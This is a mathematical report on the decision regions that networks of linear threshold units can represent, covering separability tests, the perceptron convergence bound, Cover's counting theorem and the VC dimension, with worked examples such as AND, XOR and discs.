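# Which decision regions threshold networks can represent, by number of layers and units

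## What a threshold unit computes and how layers are counted

The linear threshold unit is the oldest model of an artificial neuron and goes back to the logical model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Layered networks of these units can sort inputs into two classes. A network's decision region is the set of inputs on which its last unit outputs 1.

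The rule often taught for how many layers and units a region needs is partly wrong, and relying on it sometimes leads people to build a larger network than necessary. Under this rule, one layer gives half-planes, two layers give convex regions (regions without dents or holes), and three give arbitrary regions. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in the textbook *Neural Smithing* that even a correct answer has limits. It can prevent a futile search when no weights can produce the region, but when suitable weights exist, a training procedure may still fail to find them.

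### One unit

Let n, the input dimension, be how many numbers describe one input, so that the plane has n = 2. For an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) and a constant b, the bias, the unit outputs 1 if

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in the plane and an ordinary flat plane in three dimensions. A hyperplane together with everything on one side of it is a half-space.

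A threshold unit with inputs x and y can have both weights equal to 1 and bias −1.5. It then outputs 1 where x + y − 1.5 ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere, so its boundary is the line through (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). The point (1, 1) lies above this line and has sum 0.5, so the unit outputs 1 there. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have sums −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so it outputs 0 at all three. The unit therefore computes logical AND on the corners of the unit square.

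The weights form an arrow that points towards the side of the line where the output is 1. The line's distance from the origin is |b| divided by the length of that arrow, here 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. Doubling both weights and the bias leaves the line and the outputs unchanged. Shonkwiler notes in *Separating the Vertices of N-Cubes by Hyperplanes* that weights can therefore be rescaled when an implementation calls for it.

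Multiplying the weights and the constant by −1 swaps the sides, but the new unit still outputs 1 on the line, as the original did. The unit −x − y + 1.5 ≥ 0 therefore outputs 1 both below the line and on it. No single unit outputs 1 strictly below the line and 0 on it. For this reason, Aarts, Zwietering and Wessels (1992), in *Exact Classification With Two-Layered Perceptrons*, describe the regions of a single unit as the closed half-spaces, which include their hyperplane, plus two trivial cases, the empty set and the whole space. Both trivial cases come from setting every weight to zero.

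A second layer removes this limitation. A later unit with weight −1 and bias 0 on a hidden output u gives 1 when u = 0 and 0 when u = 1, so it reverses the first unit exactly, including on the line. Some papers, including *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (Khalife, Cheng and Basu, 2021), define a unit to output 1 only when the sum is strictly greater than zero. Single units then give open half-spaces, which exclude the hyperplane. The two conventions agree off the hyperplane.

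Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one set on each side. A single unit can classify a labelled data set correctly only if its two classes are linearly separable. Reed and Marks credit Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with pointing out this limitation.

### Cells and codes

A hidden layer is a row of threshold units between the input and the output unit. Each hidden unit defines one hyperplane, and together the hyperplanes divide the input space into cells. Each hidden unit's output is constant within a cell. Listing these outputs in order gives the cell's code, a string of 0s and 1s.

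Adding two more units beside the one above gives three: u₁ is 1 where x ≥ 0, u₂ is 1 where y ≥ 0, and u₃ is 1 where x + y − 1.5 ≥ 0. Their boundary lines enclose a right-angled triangle and divide the rest of the plane into six unbounded cells.

| Cell | A point in it | Code u₁u₂u₃ |
|---|---|---|
| The triangle | (0.5, 0.5) | 110 |
| Beyond the sloping side | (1, 1) | 111 |
| Left of the triangle | (−1, 1) | 010 |
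| Beyond the top corner | (−1, 3) | 011 |
| Below the triangle | (1, −1) | 100 |
| Beyond the right corner | (3, −1) | 101 |
| Below and left of the origin | (−1, −1) | 000 |

Three digits allow eight codes, but there are only seven cells. The code 001 is missing because x and y would both have to be negative and have a sum of at least 1.5, which is impossible.

Seven is the most that three lines can do. Two crossing lines make four cells. A third line meets the other two at two points, which divide it into three pieces, and each piece splits one old cell in two, so 4 + 3 = 7. The same argument works in any dimension. For h hyperplanes in n dimensions the largest possible number of cells is

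C(h,0) + C(h,1) + … + C(h,n),

where C(h,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of h. Hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three pass through one point. Three parallel lines make only four cells, and three lines through a common point make six.

The gap between cells and codes widens quickly. Weenink's *Aspects of Neural Nets* (1991) lists 11 cells for four lines in the plane, against 16 codes, and 56 cells for ten lines, against 1,024 codes. With ten inputs, ten hyperplanes in general position make all 1,024 cells. Every code can occur as long as there are no more hidden units than inputs.

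Each three-digit code is a corner of a cube with side 1, so the hidden layer maps the input plane to seven of the cube's corners. The output unit takes the three digits as inputs and defines a plane that cuts the cube. The decision region consists of the cells whose corners lie on the side where the unit outputs 1. To pick out the triangle, let the output unit compute u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − 1.5 ≥ 0. The sum is 0.5 at the corner 110 and −0.5 or less at the other six occupied corners. It is −2.5 at the corner 001, but this value doesn't matter because no input produces that code. Shonkwiler marks such a corner "don't care".

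So the output unit has the same limitation as a single unit working directly on the inputs. Some hyperplane must separate the corners that should give 1 from those that should give 0, and the unused corners may fall on either side.

Later layers receive only the code, which is the same for every point in a cell, so all points in a cell get the same final output no matter how many layers follow. Each decision region is therefore a union of cells, and each of its sides lies along a hyperplane of the first hidden layer.

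### What counts as representing a region

A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any intersection of them, so every cell is convex. A polyhedral region is a finite union of finite intersections of half-spaces. It has flat sides and may have dents, holes or several separate pieces. An L-shape, a square ring and a pair of distant triangles are polyhedral but not convex, while a disc is convex but not polyhedral. Every decision region of a threshold network, at any depth, is polyhedral because it is a union of finitely many cells, each of which is an intersection of half-spaces.

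A region may or may not include its sides, and authors differ on whether a network must be correct there. A network is exact if it is correct at every point, and correct almost everywhere if it is correct except on a set of zero volume (zero area, in the plane). The triangle network above outputs 1 on the two legs but 0 on the sloping side, where u₃ is already 1. If the task was the triangle with all three sides, this network is correct almost everywhere but not exact. An exact version replaces the third hidden unit with one that outputs 1 where 1.5 − x − y ≥ 0, and its output unit outputs 1 where u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 2.5 ≥ 0.

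Aarts and colleagues require the network to match the region exactly. Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy, in *Multilayer neural networks*, require agreement only almost everywhere and ignore the hyperplanes. Khalife and colleagues argue that only the full-dimensional pieces matter in practice, since data points have zero probability of landing on a boundary. That assumption is reasonable for measurements that vary continuously but poor for whole-number inputs. For example, the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) both lie on the line x + y = 1.

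The regions a network can represent also depend on its output unit. A threshold output is always 0 or 1. A linear output is the unit's weighted sum, and the network represents a region only if that sum is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. For example, a network with a threshold output can represent the unit square using four hidden units, which output 1 where x ≥ 0, 1 − x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 1 − y ≥ 0 respectively. Their outputs add up to 4 in the square, 3 beside one of its sides and 2 diagonally beyond a corner, so a threshold at 3.5 gives the square exactly.

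Khalife and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and a linear output cannot represent the square, however many units it has. When the input crosses the line x = 0, the weighted sum jumps by an amount that depends only on the output weights of the units whose boundary is that line. The jump is therefore the same all along the line, except at the few points where other lines cross it. But the square requires a jump of 1 at height 0.5 and no jump at height 5.

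If a linear-output network gives exactly 1 on the region and 0 elsewhere, thresholding its output at 0.5 turns it into a threshold-output network with the same hidden layers. Conversely, adding a linear unit that passes on the output of a threshold-output network turns it into a linear-output network. The old output unit then counts as an extra hidden layer of width one, where width is the number of units in a layer. From here on, networks have a threshold output unless stated otherwise.

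### Counting layers

In this report, the inputs do not count as a layer because they do no computing. A one-layer network has only an output unit, a two-layer network also has one hidden layer, and a three-layer network has two hidden layers and an output unit. Weenink, Aarts and colleagues, and Khalife and colleagues all count this way, but other authors do not.

| Hidden layers | Inputs not counted | Inputs counted |
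|---|---|---|
| 0 | one layer | two layers |
| 1 | two layers | three layers |
| 2 | three layers | four layers |

The textbook *Pattern Classification* follows the right-hand column, so its "two-layer networks" have no hidden layer. A third convention counts only hidden layers, as when Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, writes "single layer" for a network with one hidden layer. Reed and Marks mix conventions within a single chapter, using "three layers" for a network with two hidden layers and, a few paragraphs later, "three-layer nets" for networks with one. It is safest to check how many hidden layers an author means before using a published result.

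### Lippmann's rule

The rule about half-planes, convex regions and arbitrary regions goes back to a 1987 introduction to neural networks by Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Huang and Lippmann restated it soon afterwards in *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers*, giving the number of hidden layers in brackets to make the counting clear. They wrote that earlier work had led to procedures for constructing "convex decision regions with two-layer perceptrons (one hidden layer)" and arbitrary regions with three-layer perceptrons (two hidden layers). A perceptron here is a network of threshold units.

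This wording describes regions that two layers can form but does not limit them to those regions, and the same paper goes on to show disconnected regions formed by one hidden layer. Yet Aarts and colleagues report the 1987 article as stating that a two-layer network can classify a region only if it is convex, and many readers have understood the rule that way. Reed and Marks explain how the mistake arises. In the standard three-layer construction, units in the second hidden layer respond to convex regions. Removing the last layer makes those units the outputs, so it is easy to suppose that one hidden layer can form only convex regions.

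*Classification ability of single hidden layer feedforward neural networks* (Huang, Chen and Babri, 2000) still introduced the second and third parts of the rule as "well known". The online course chapter *More layers* teaches that two layers can classify points in a convex region, then adds a third layer to make a triangle with a triangular hollow and concludes that "three layers provide full functionality". These statements are all true if "any region" means any region with flat sides, as the chapter specifies. But a student who reads them in that order will probably conclude, wrongly, that the hollow triangle needs the third layer.

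The first part of the rule is exact, because one unit can represent only half-spaces and the two trivial cases. The second part is a sufficient condition that people have mistaken for a limit. One hidden layer can represent every convex polyhedral region and also many non-convex regions. The third part holds for polyhedral regions, since two hidden layers can represent all of them, but not for regions such as a disc, which no number of layers can represent exactly.

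To find a network for a given region or labelled set of points, it makes sense to start with the simplest, a single unit. If one unit is not enough, it may still work with fixed features, such as the product xy, added to the inputs. The next option is one hidden layer, after checking the region for the known obstructions that rule such a network out. If there is one, the next option is two hidden layers, which always suffice for regions with flat sides. The last step is to choose the widths.

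## Testing whether one unit is enough

The best-known task that a single unit cannot do is XOR ("exclusive or"). It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b to compute XOR on all four points, four inequalities must hold.

| Input | XOR | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | b < 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b ≥ 0 |
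| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ + b ≥ 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the inequalities for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both, so no single unit can compute XOR, although a network with one hidden layer can.

The contradiction arises because (1, 0) + (0, 1) and (0, 0) + (1, 1) both equal (1, 1). Every failure of a single unit on a finite set of points has a similar cause, though the equal quantities are usually weighted averages of the points in each class rather than plain sums.

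### The convex hull test

The convex hull of a finite set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. In the plane, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band around the points. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no points.

To prove one half of the result, suppose a unit has w·x + b ≥ 0 at every point of a set A and w·x + b < 0 at every point of a set B. The value of w·x + b at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it is at least zero throughout the convex hull of A and negative throughout the convex hull of B. The hulls therefore cannot meet.

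For the other half, suppose the hulls do not meet. Let p in the hull of A and q in the hull of B be the points closest together. The hyperplane halfway between p and q, perpendicular to the segment joining them, separates the sets. If some point a of A were nearer to this hyperplane than p, or beyond it, a small step from p towards a would shorten the distance to q, contradicting the choice of p. The same argument covers B. The separating unit has w = p − q and b = −w·m, where m is the midpoint of p and q.

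For AND, A is the single point (1, 1) and B contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hull of B is a triangle, and its nearest point to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). This gives w = (0.5, 0.5), m = (0.75, 0.75) and b = −0.75. Doubling w and b gives x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0, which is the AND unit from earlier.

For XOR, the point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and also halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1). It therefore lies in the convex hulls of both classes, so no choice of weights lets a single threshold unit compute XOR.

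### A linear program that finds the weights

In the plane a drawing usually settles the question. With more inputs, a linear program does. This is a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it. Give each point x a label y, which is 1 if the unit should output 1 and −1 if it should output 0. Then y(w·x + b) is positive when x is strictly on the correct side of the hyperplane. The program is:

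maximise t

subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ t for every labelled point, and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight wⱼ.

Setting the unknowns w, b and t to zero satisfies every inequality, so the largest t is never negative. The two classes are linearly separable exactly when the largest t is positive, and the solver then returns weights that separate them. If they are separable, some hyperplane separates them without passing through any point, because there are finitely many points and the hyperplane can be shifted slightly.

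Both t and the limits on the weights are necessary. With 0 in place of t, the all-zero unit would satisfy the program on any data. Without the limits, doubling a successful w, b and t would always give a better solution, so a solver would report an unbounded problem.

For AND, the inequalities are w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ t for (1, 1), −b ≥ t for (0, 0), −w₁ − b ≥ t for (1, 0) and −w₂ − b ≥ t for (0, 1). Adding the inequalities for (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives w₂ ≥ 2t. Since w₂ is at most 1, t is at most 0.5. Setting w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5 gives t = 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5. AND is separable because this maximum is positive.

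For XOR, the inequalities are w₁ + b ≥ t, w₂ + b ≥ t, −b ≥ t and −w₁ − w₂ − b ≥ t. Adding all four gives 0 ≥ 4t, so the largest possible t is 0. XOR is therefore not separable, since separability requires t > 0.

A solver also returns a multiplier for each inequality, which measures how much that inequality limits t. When the best t is 0, the multipliers within each class add up to 1/2. Doubling them gives weights for averaging the points of each class, and the two averages coincide. For XOR, all four multipliers can be 1/4, and both averages are again (0.5, 0.5). The solver's output therefore includes a proof that one unit is not enough.

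Rounding is the main practical problem. If a solver returns a t of 0.000000001, the gap may be real but narrow, or the value may be an error in the last digits. Checking the returned weights in exact arithmetic will show whether they classify every point correctly. If they don't, the next thing to check is whether the class averages really coincide. It also helps to search the data first for identical inputs with opposite labels, since a single such pair makes separation impossible.

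### Kirchberger's theorem

Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to every input x turns the bias b into an ordinary weight. If z = y(x, 1) for each input x with label y = ±1, then a unit with v = (w, b) puts every point strictly on the correct side exactly when v·z > 0 for every z. *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (2026) states that such a v exists if and only if the origin lies outside the convex hull of the z vectors. For XOR, these vectors are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, −1). Their average is the origin, so the origin lies in their convex hull and no single unit can represent XOR.

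Paul Kirchberger proved in 1902 that if a finite set of labelled points in n dimensions is not linearly separable, then some subset of at most n + 2 of the points is not separable either. Hochstättler, Keip and Knauer (2021), in *Kirchberger's Theorem for Complexes of Oriented Matroids*, illustrate this with black and white sheep in a meadow. If, for any four sheep, a straight fence can separate the black from the white, then one straight fence can do so for the whole flock.

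Kirchberger's original proof has been described as long and hard to understand, but a later theorem by Constantin Carathéodory makes it short. The theorem states that any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. If the data are not separable, the origin is a weighted average of the signed vectors z, and n + 2 of these vectors are enough because they have n + 1 coordinates. The last coordinate of each z is its label, so the two classes have equal total weight, and rescaling the weights gives a point in the convex hulls of both classes.

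So if one unit cannot classify all the points correctly, it already fails on some small subset of them. In the plane, that subset needs at most four points. Three can be enough, for example when a point labelled 0 lies on the segment between two points labelled 1. But checking every subset becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A hundred points in the plane have 3,921,225 subsets of four, which a computer can check, but with ten inputs there are about 10¹⁵ subsets of twelve. The linear program needs only a hundred inequalities for the points in either case.

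### The perceptron rule

The perceptron rule, introduced by Frank Rosenblatt in 1958, is an older method that needs no solver. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the points in turn, adding z to v whenever v·z ≤ 0. For a point labelled 1, this adds the input to the weights and 1 to the bias. For a point labelled −1, it subtracts them. The rule stops after a full pass without corrections.

On AND, with the points in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), the first correction changes v from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, −1). The point (1, 1) then has a sum of −1, so the rule adds (1, 1, 1) and v becomes (1, 1, 0). After 18 corrections v is (2, 3, −4), and the next pass makes no corrections. The unit 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 ≥ 0 gives sums of 1 at (1, 1) and −4, −2 and −1 at the other three points. It computes AND correctly but differs from the unit that the hull test produced.

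If the data are separable, the rule always stops, and there is a limit on the number of corrections it makes. Let u be a vector of length 1 with u·z ≥ γ for every z, where γ > 0 is the margin, and let R be the length of the longest z.

- Each correction raises v·u by at least γ. After k corrections v·u is at least kγ, so the length of v is at least kγ too.
- Each correction changes the squared length of v by 2v·z plus the squared length of z. The rule corrects only when v·z ≤ 0, so the increase is at most R². After k corrections the squared length of v is at most kR².

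Together these give k²γ² ≤ kR², so the rule makes at most (R/γ)² corrections. For AND, the longest z is (1, 1, 1), so R² = 3. The u with the largest γ is (2, 2, −3)/√17, so γ² = 1/17 and the limit is 51 corrections, compared with the 18 above.

Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave this style of proof, in which a lower bound on the length of v eventually exceeds an upper bound. Novikoff allowed any starting weights and noted that the theorem was already among the field's "most often re-proved results". *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) adds a computer-checked proof. It measures R on the vectors with the extra coordinate, as the proof requires when the unit has a bias. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states the bound using only the input points and a margin that omits the bias, a version that applies to hyperplanes through the origin.

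If the data are not separable, the rule never stops. On XOR, with the points in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), it corrects v at every step. The vector becomes (0, 0, −1), then (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 1), and then (0, 0, 0) again, so the same four steps repeat forever.

If v returns to an earlier value, the data are not separable, because on separable data every correction raises v·u for any separating vector u. The vectors z added between the two occurrences sum to zero, so the origin is a weighted average of them. A long run without a return does not show whether the data are separable, because separable data with a small margin can also require many corrections.

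Block and Levin proved in 1970 that v stays bounded on non-separable data, however long the rule runs. According to *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016), their proof closed a gap in an earlier one by Minsky and Papert. If the inputs are whole numbers, v has whole-number entries, and only finitely many such vectors fit within any bound. On non-separable data, the rule must therefore eventually return to an earlier v, so in principle it can show whether or not the data are separable.

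In practice the perceptron rule may take far too long to finish. Sundgot and Gulliksen, in *The Perceptron Algorithm*, construct separable sets of 0/1 inputs on which the rule needs at least 4(d/4)^(d/2) corrections, whatever order the points are presented in, where d counts the weights and the bias. With 15 inputs d is 16, and 16 labelled points are enough to force 262,144 corrections. With 31 inputs the number exceeds 10¹⁵. The linear program's best t for the 31-input example is less than one millionth, which is close to the rounding tolerance of common solvers, so a case like this needs exact arithmetic.

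### Whole regions

To represent a region, a single unit must classify every point in the input space correctly, whereas for a finite data set it only has to be correct at the given points. One unit is therefore enough only if the region is a half-space, the whole space or the empty set. Apart from boundary points, this is the case exactly when the region and its complement are both convex.

The test works because two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a hyperplane, though both may touch it. Since a region and its complement fill the whole space, the region contains every point strictly on one side of this hyperplane, and the complement contains every point strictly on the other. Only the points on the hyperplane can belong to either set, and for an exact match the region must contain all of them. For example, the set of all points above the horizontal axis together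 with the right half of that axis is convex, and so is its complement, but a single unit represents this set almost everywhere rather than exactly.

One threshold unit cannot represent a region if some line segment has both ends in the region and a point between them outside it, or both ends outside and a point between them inside. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) is convex, but it fails the second condition because (−1, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) lie outside it and their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) lies inside. One unit cannot represent any nonempty bounded region, because a long enough segment centered at any point in the region has both ends outside.

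Inputs often cannot take every value, and the unit needs to be correct only on the values that occur. If both inputs always lie between 0 and 1, one unit can pick out the triangular corner of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. The hull test then applies to the two parts of the square. Applying it to curved shapes may be difficult. *How Hard is it to be a Star?* (2025) covers closed, bounded sets described by polynomial inequalities. Kirchberger's theorem still holds for these sets, so checking every group of n + 2 points is enough to tell whether a hyperplane can separate two of them with a gap. But deciding whether such a hyperplane exists is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a polynomial formula holds for all real numbers, and it remains hard if the sets may touch the hyperplane.

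### Inputs that are 0 or 1

When the inputs are 0 or 1, a quick test can show that one unit is not enough, without using convex hulls. If an input's weight is positive, changing that input from 0 to 1 raises the sum whatever the other inputs are, so the output can switch on but never off. A negative weight has the opposite effect. A single unit therefore cannot compute a function if the same change switches the output on for one setting of the other inputs and off for another.

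XOR fails this test because changing x₁ from 0 to 1 switches the output on when x₂ = 0 and off when x₂ = 1. Parity of three or more inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, fails for the same reason.

Passing the test is not enough, however. Consider the function "x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or x₃ and x₄ are both 1". Changing any input from 0 to 1 can only switch it on. The points (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) should give 1, while (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) should give 0. But

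(1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

If a unit computed the function, adding its inequalities for the first pair would give w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b ≥ 0, but adding those for the second pair would make the same sum negative, which is a contradiction. The point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) lies in both convex hulls. By Kirchberger's theorem, a certificate in four dimensions needs at most six points, and here four are enough.

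The linear program determines whether one unit is enough for any Boolean function of n variables, but it needs one inequality for each of the 2ⁿ input combinations, or about a million when n = 20. Starting from a short logical formula does not avoid this difficulty in general. Deciding whether a single unit can compute the function given by an and-or formula is co-NP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every formula.

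### How often one unit is enough

The tests so far apply to one labelling at a time. For points in general position, we can also count exactly how many of the 2ᴺ labellings of N points a single unit can produce. Points are in general position when no hyperplane contains more than n of them, so in the plane no three are on a line. The count, written L(N, n), is the same for every such arrangement.

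Suppose we know the number of separable labellings of N points, and add a new point p. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to p in at least one way, since a separating hyperplane puts p on one side or the other. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through p. If one does, shifting it slightly to either side gives p either label and leaves the old labels unchanged. Conversely, if one separating unit gives p a positive sum and another gives it a negative sum, some weighted average of the two gives p a sum of zero and still separates the old points.

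The number of labellings that extend in both ways is L(N, n − 1), because forcing the hyperplane to go through p uses up one dimension. In the plane, when a line through p with one side marked as the side that gives 1 turns through a full circle, it passes over each of the N old points twice. It changes one label each time, so it produces 2N labellings. N points on a straight line also have 2N labellings, because a cut in any of the N − 1 gaps gives two labellings, and two more give all the points the same label.

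This gives the recurrence

L(N + 1, n) = L(N, n) + L(N, n − 1).

A single point has L(1, n) = 2 labellings. With no inputs at all, a unit has only its bias and gives every point the same output, so L(N, 0) = 2. The solution is

L(N, n) = 2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n)].

It has the right starting values, and it satisfies the recurrence because C(N, k) = C(N−1, k) + C(N−1, k−1).

| Number of points N | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
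|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labellings | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Separable on a line (n = 1) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Separable in the plane (n = 2) | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 | 92 |
| Separable in space (n = 3) | 8 | 16 | 30 | 52 | 260 |

With four points in the plane, 14 of the 16 labellings are separable. With six points half are, and with ten only 9%.

The count is usually named after Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. He had already given this proof in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem* (Orhan, 2014) works through the recurrence step by step. Both use hyperplanes through the origin, so a unit with n inputs and a bias corresponds to n + 1 dimensions in their formulas.

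Each labelled point defines a hyperplane v·z = 0 in the space of weights. All the weights inside one cell between these hyperplanes produce the same labelling, so counting labellings is the same as counting cells. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the cell count to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

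### Capacity

The chance that a random labelling is separable is L(N, n)/2ᴺ, which equals the chance of getting at most n heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N = 2(n + 1) there are 2n + 1 tosses, and at most n heads is exactly as likely as at most n tails, so the chance is one half. Cover therefore defined the capacity of a unit as 2(n + 1) points, or two per adjustable weight, counting the bias. He also showed that if randomly labelled points arrive one at a time, the number a unit can separate before the first failure averages 2(n + 1), which is six in the plane.

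As points are added, the share of labellings that one unit can separate falls gradually when there are few inputs and abruptly when there are many. In the plane, the share is 69% for five points and 34% for seven. A unit with 100 inputs has a capacity of 202 points. It can separate about 99.9% of random labellings of 162 points, but only about 0.5% of labellings of 242.

These percentages assume random labels, but real labels usually depend on the inputs. If the labels come from a single unit, they are separable for any number of points. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) derives upper limits on the chance of separability when the labels depend on one weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. One unit can produce every labelling of the points if it has at least as many inputs as there are points and no point is a weighted sum of the others.

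Separability also does little to determine how the unit will classify a new point. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two units that both fit the old points give it different outputs. By the argument behind the recurrence, a new point is ambiguous for a fraction L(N, n − 1)/L(N, n) of the separable labellings. For six points in the plane this is 12/32, or 37.5%, and for ten it is 20/92, or about 22%. With many inputs and only 2(n + 1) randomly labelled points, nearly every new point is ambiguous.

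### The VC dimension and Radon's theorem

Capacity is about typical labellings. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a stricter measure. It is the largest number of points that can be positioned so that a unit can produce every labelling of them. For a single unit with n inputs, it is n + 1.

Setting N = n + 1 in the formula shows that one unit can produce every labelling of some set of n + 1 points. The sum then includes all the binomial coefficients from C(n, 0) to C(n, n), which add up to 2ⁿ, so L is 2ⁿ⁺¹, the total number of labellings. In the plane, one unit can produce every labelling of any three points that are not on a line.

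A theorem that Johann Radon published in 1921 shows that n + 2 points in n dimensions are too many for a single unit to label in every possible way. The theorem states that any such points split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The proof uses n + 2 multipliers, not all zero, that add up to zero and make the weighted sum of the points zero. Such multipliers always exist because these conditions are n + 1 homogeneous linear equations in n + 2 unknowns. The points with positive multipliers form one group, and the rest form the other. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation and dividing by the sum of the positive multipliers shows that the two groups have a weighted average in common. A single unit therefore cannot give 1 to every point in one group and 0 to every point in the other.

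For the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), the multipliers 2, 1, 1 and −4 work, because 2(0, 0) + (4, 0) + (0, 4) = (4, 4) = 4(1, 1). The point (1, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no single unit can give it one label and the triangle's corners the other. For the corners of the unit square, the multipliers are 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and −1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their signs split the corners as XOR does. Hochstättler and colleagues use Radon's theorem in the same way to explain why the number in Kirchberger's theorem is n + 2.

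For n + 2 points in general position, the formula gives 2ⁿ⁺² − 2 separable labellings. The two that are not separable are Radon's split and the same split with its labels reversed. This is why 14 of the 16 labellings of four such points in the plane are separable.

### Boolean functions that one unit can compute

A Boolean function gives 0 or 1 for every combination of 0/1 inputs, and it is a threshold function if one unit can compute it. *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists how many there are for each number of inputs n, with references to tables from the 1960s and 1970s. The table below also gives the number of functions in which each input can only raise the output or only lower it, and the value of Cover's formula for 2ⁿ points.

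| Inputs n | All Boolean functions | Each input pushes one way | Cover's formula | Threshold functions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 128 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,170 | 3,882 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 230,540 | 412,736 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

With two inputs, one unit can compute every function except XOR and its opposite, which gives 1 when the inputs are equal. For up to three inputs, checking the direction of each input is enough to tell whether one unit can compute a function. With four inputs, 288 functions pass this test although no unit can compute them, including the one with x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ above. With five inputs, more than half of the functions that pass are not threshold functions.

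Cover's formula is exact for two inputs, since no three corners of a square are on a line. With three or more inputs its count is too high, because four corners of a cube can share a plane, so the points are no longer in general position. The formula still gives an upper limit. At most 2 to the power n² of the 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions of n inputs are threshold functions, so the share one unit can compute shrinks quickly as n grows. With ten inputs, one unit can compute at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions.

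## Giving one unit fixed features instead of another layer

When no single unit fits a set of points or a region, one remedy is to keep the single unit and change its inputs. Choose some functions of the input, f₁(x), …, f_d(x), called features, and let the unit output 1 where

w₁f₁(x) + … + w_d f_d(x) + b ≥ 0.

Training changes only the unit's weights and bias, not the features. The weighted sum is linear in the weights even if the features are nonlinear in the inputs, so the hull test, the linear program and the perceptron rule still work when run on the feature values instead of the raw inputs. Cover showed that the count of separable labellings also applies when the points' feature vectors are in general position.

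### A disc and XOR

The disc of radius 2 around the origin consists of the points with x² + y² ≤ 4. If the unit receives u = x² and v = y², its condition is 4 − u − v ≥ 0, which is a half-plane in u and v. The point (x, y) = (1, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and lies inside the disc, while (2, 1) gives 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 and lies outside.

A disc centred elsewhere needs x and y as inputs as well. For centre (1, 2) and radius 2, multiplying out 4 − (x − 1)² − (y − 2)² ≥ 0 gives

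−x² − y² + 2x + 4y − 1 ≥ 0.

The sum is 4 at the centre, 0 at the edge point (3, 2) and −1 at the origin. This unit represents the disc exactly. No network of threshold units that takes only x and y as inputs can do so, whatever its depth, because a disc is not polyhedral.

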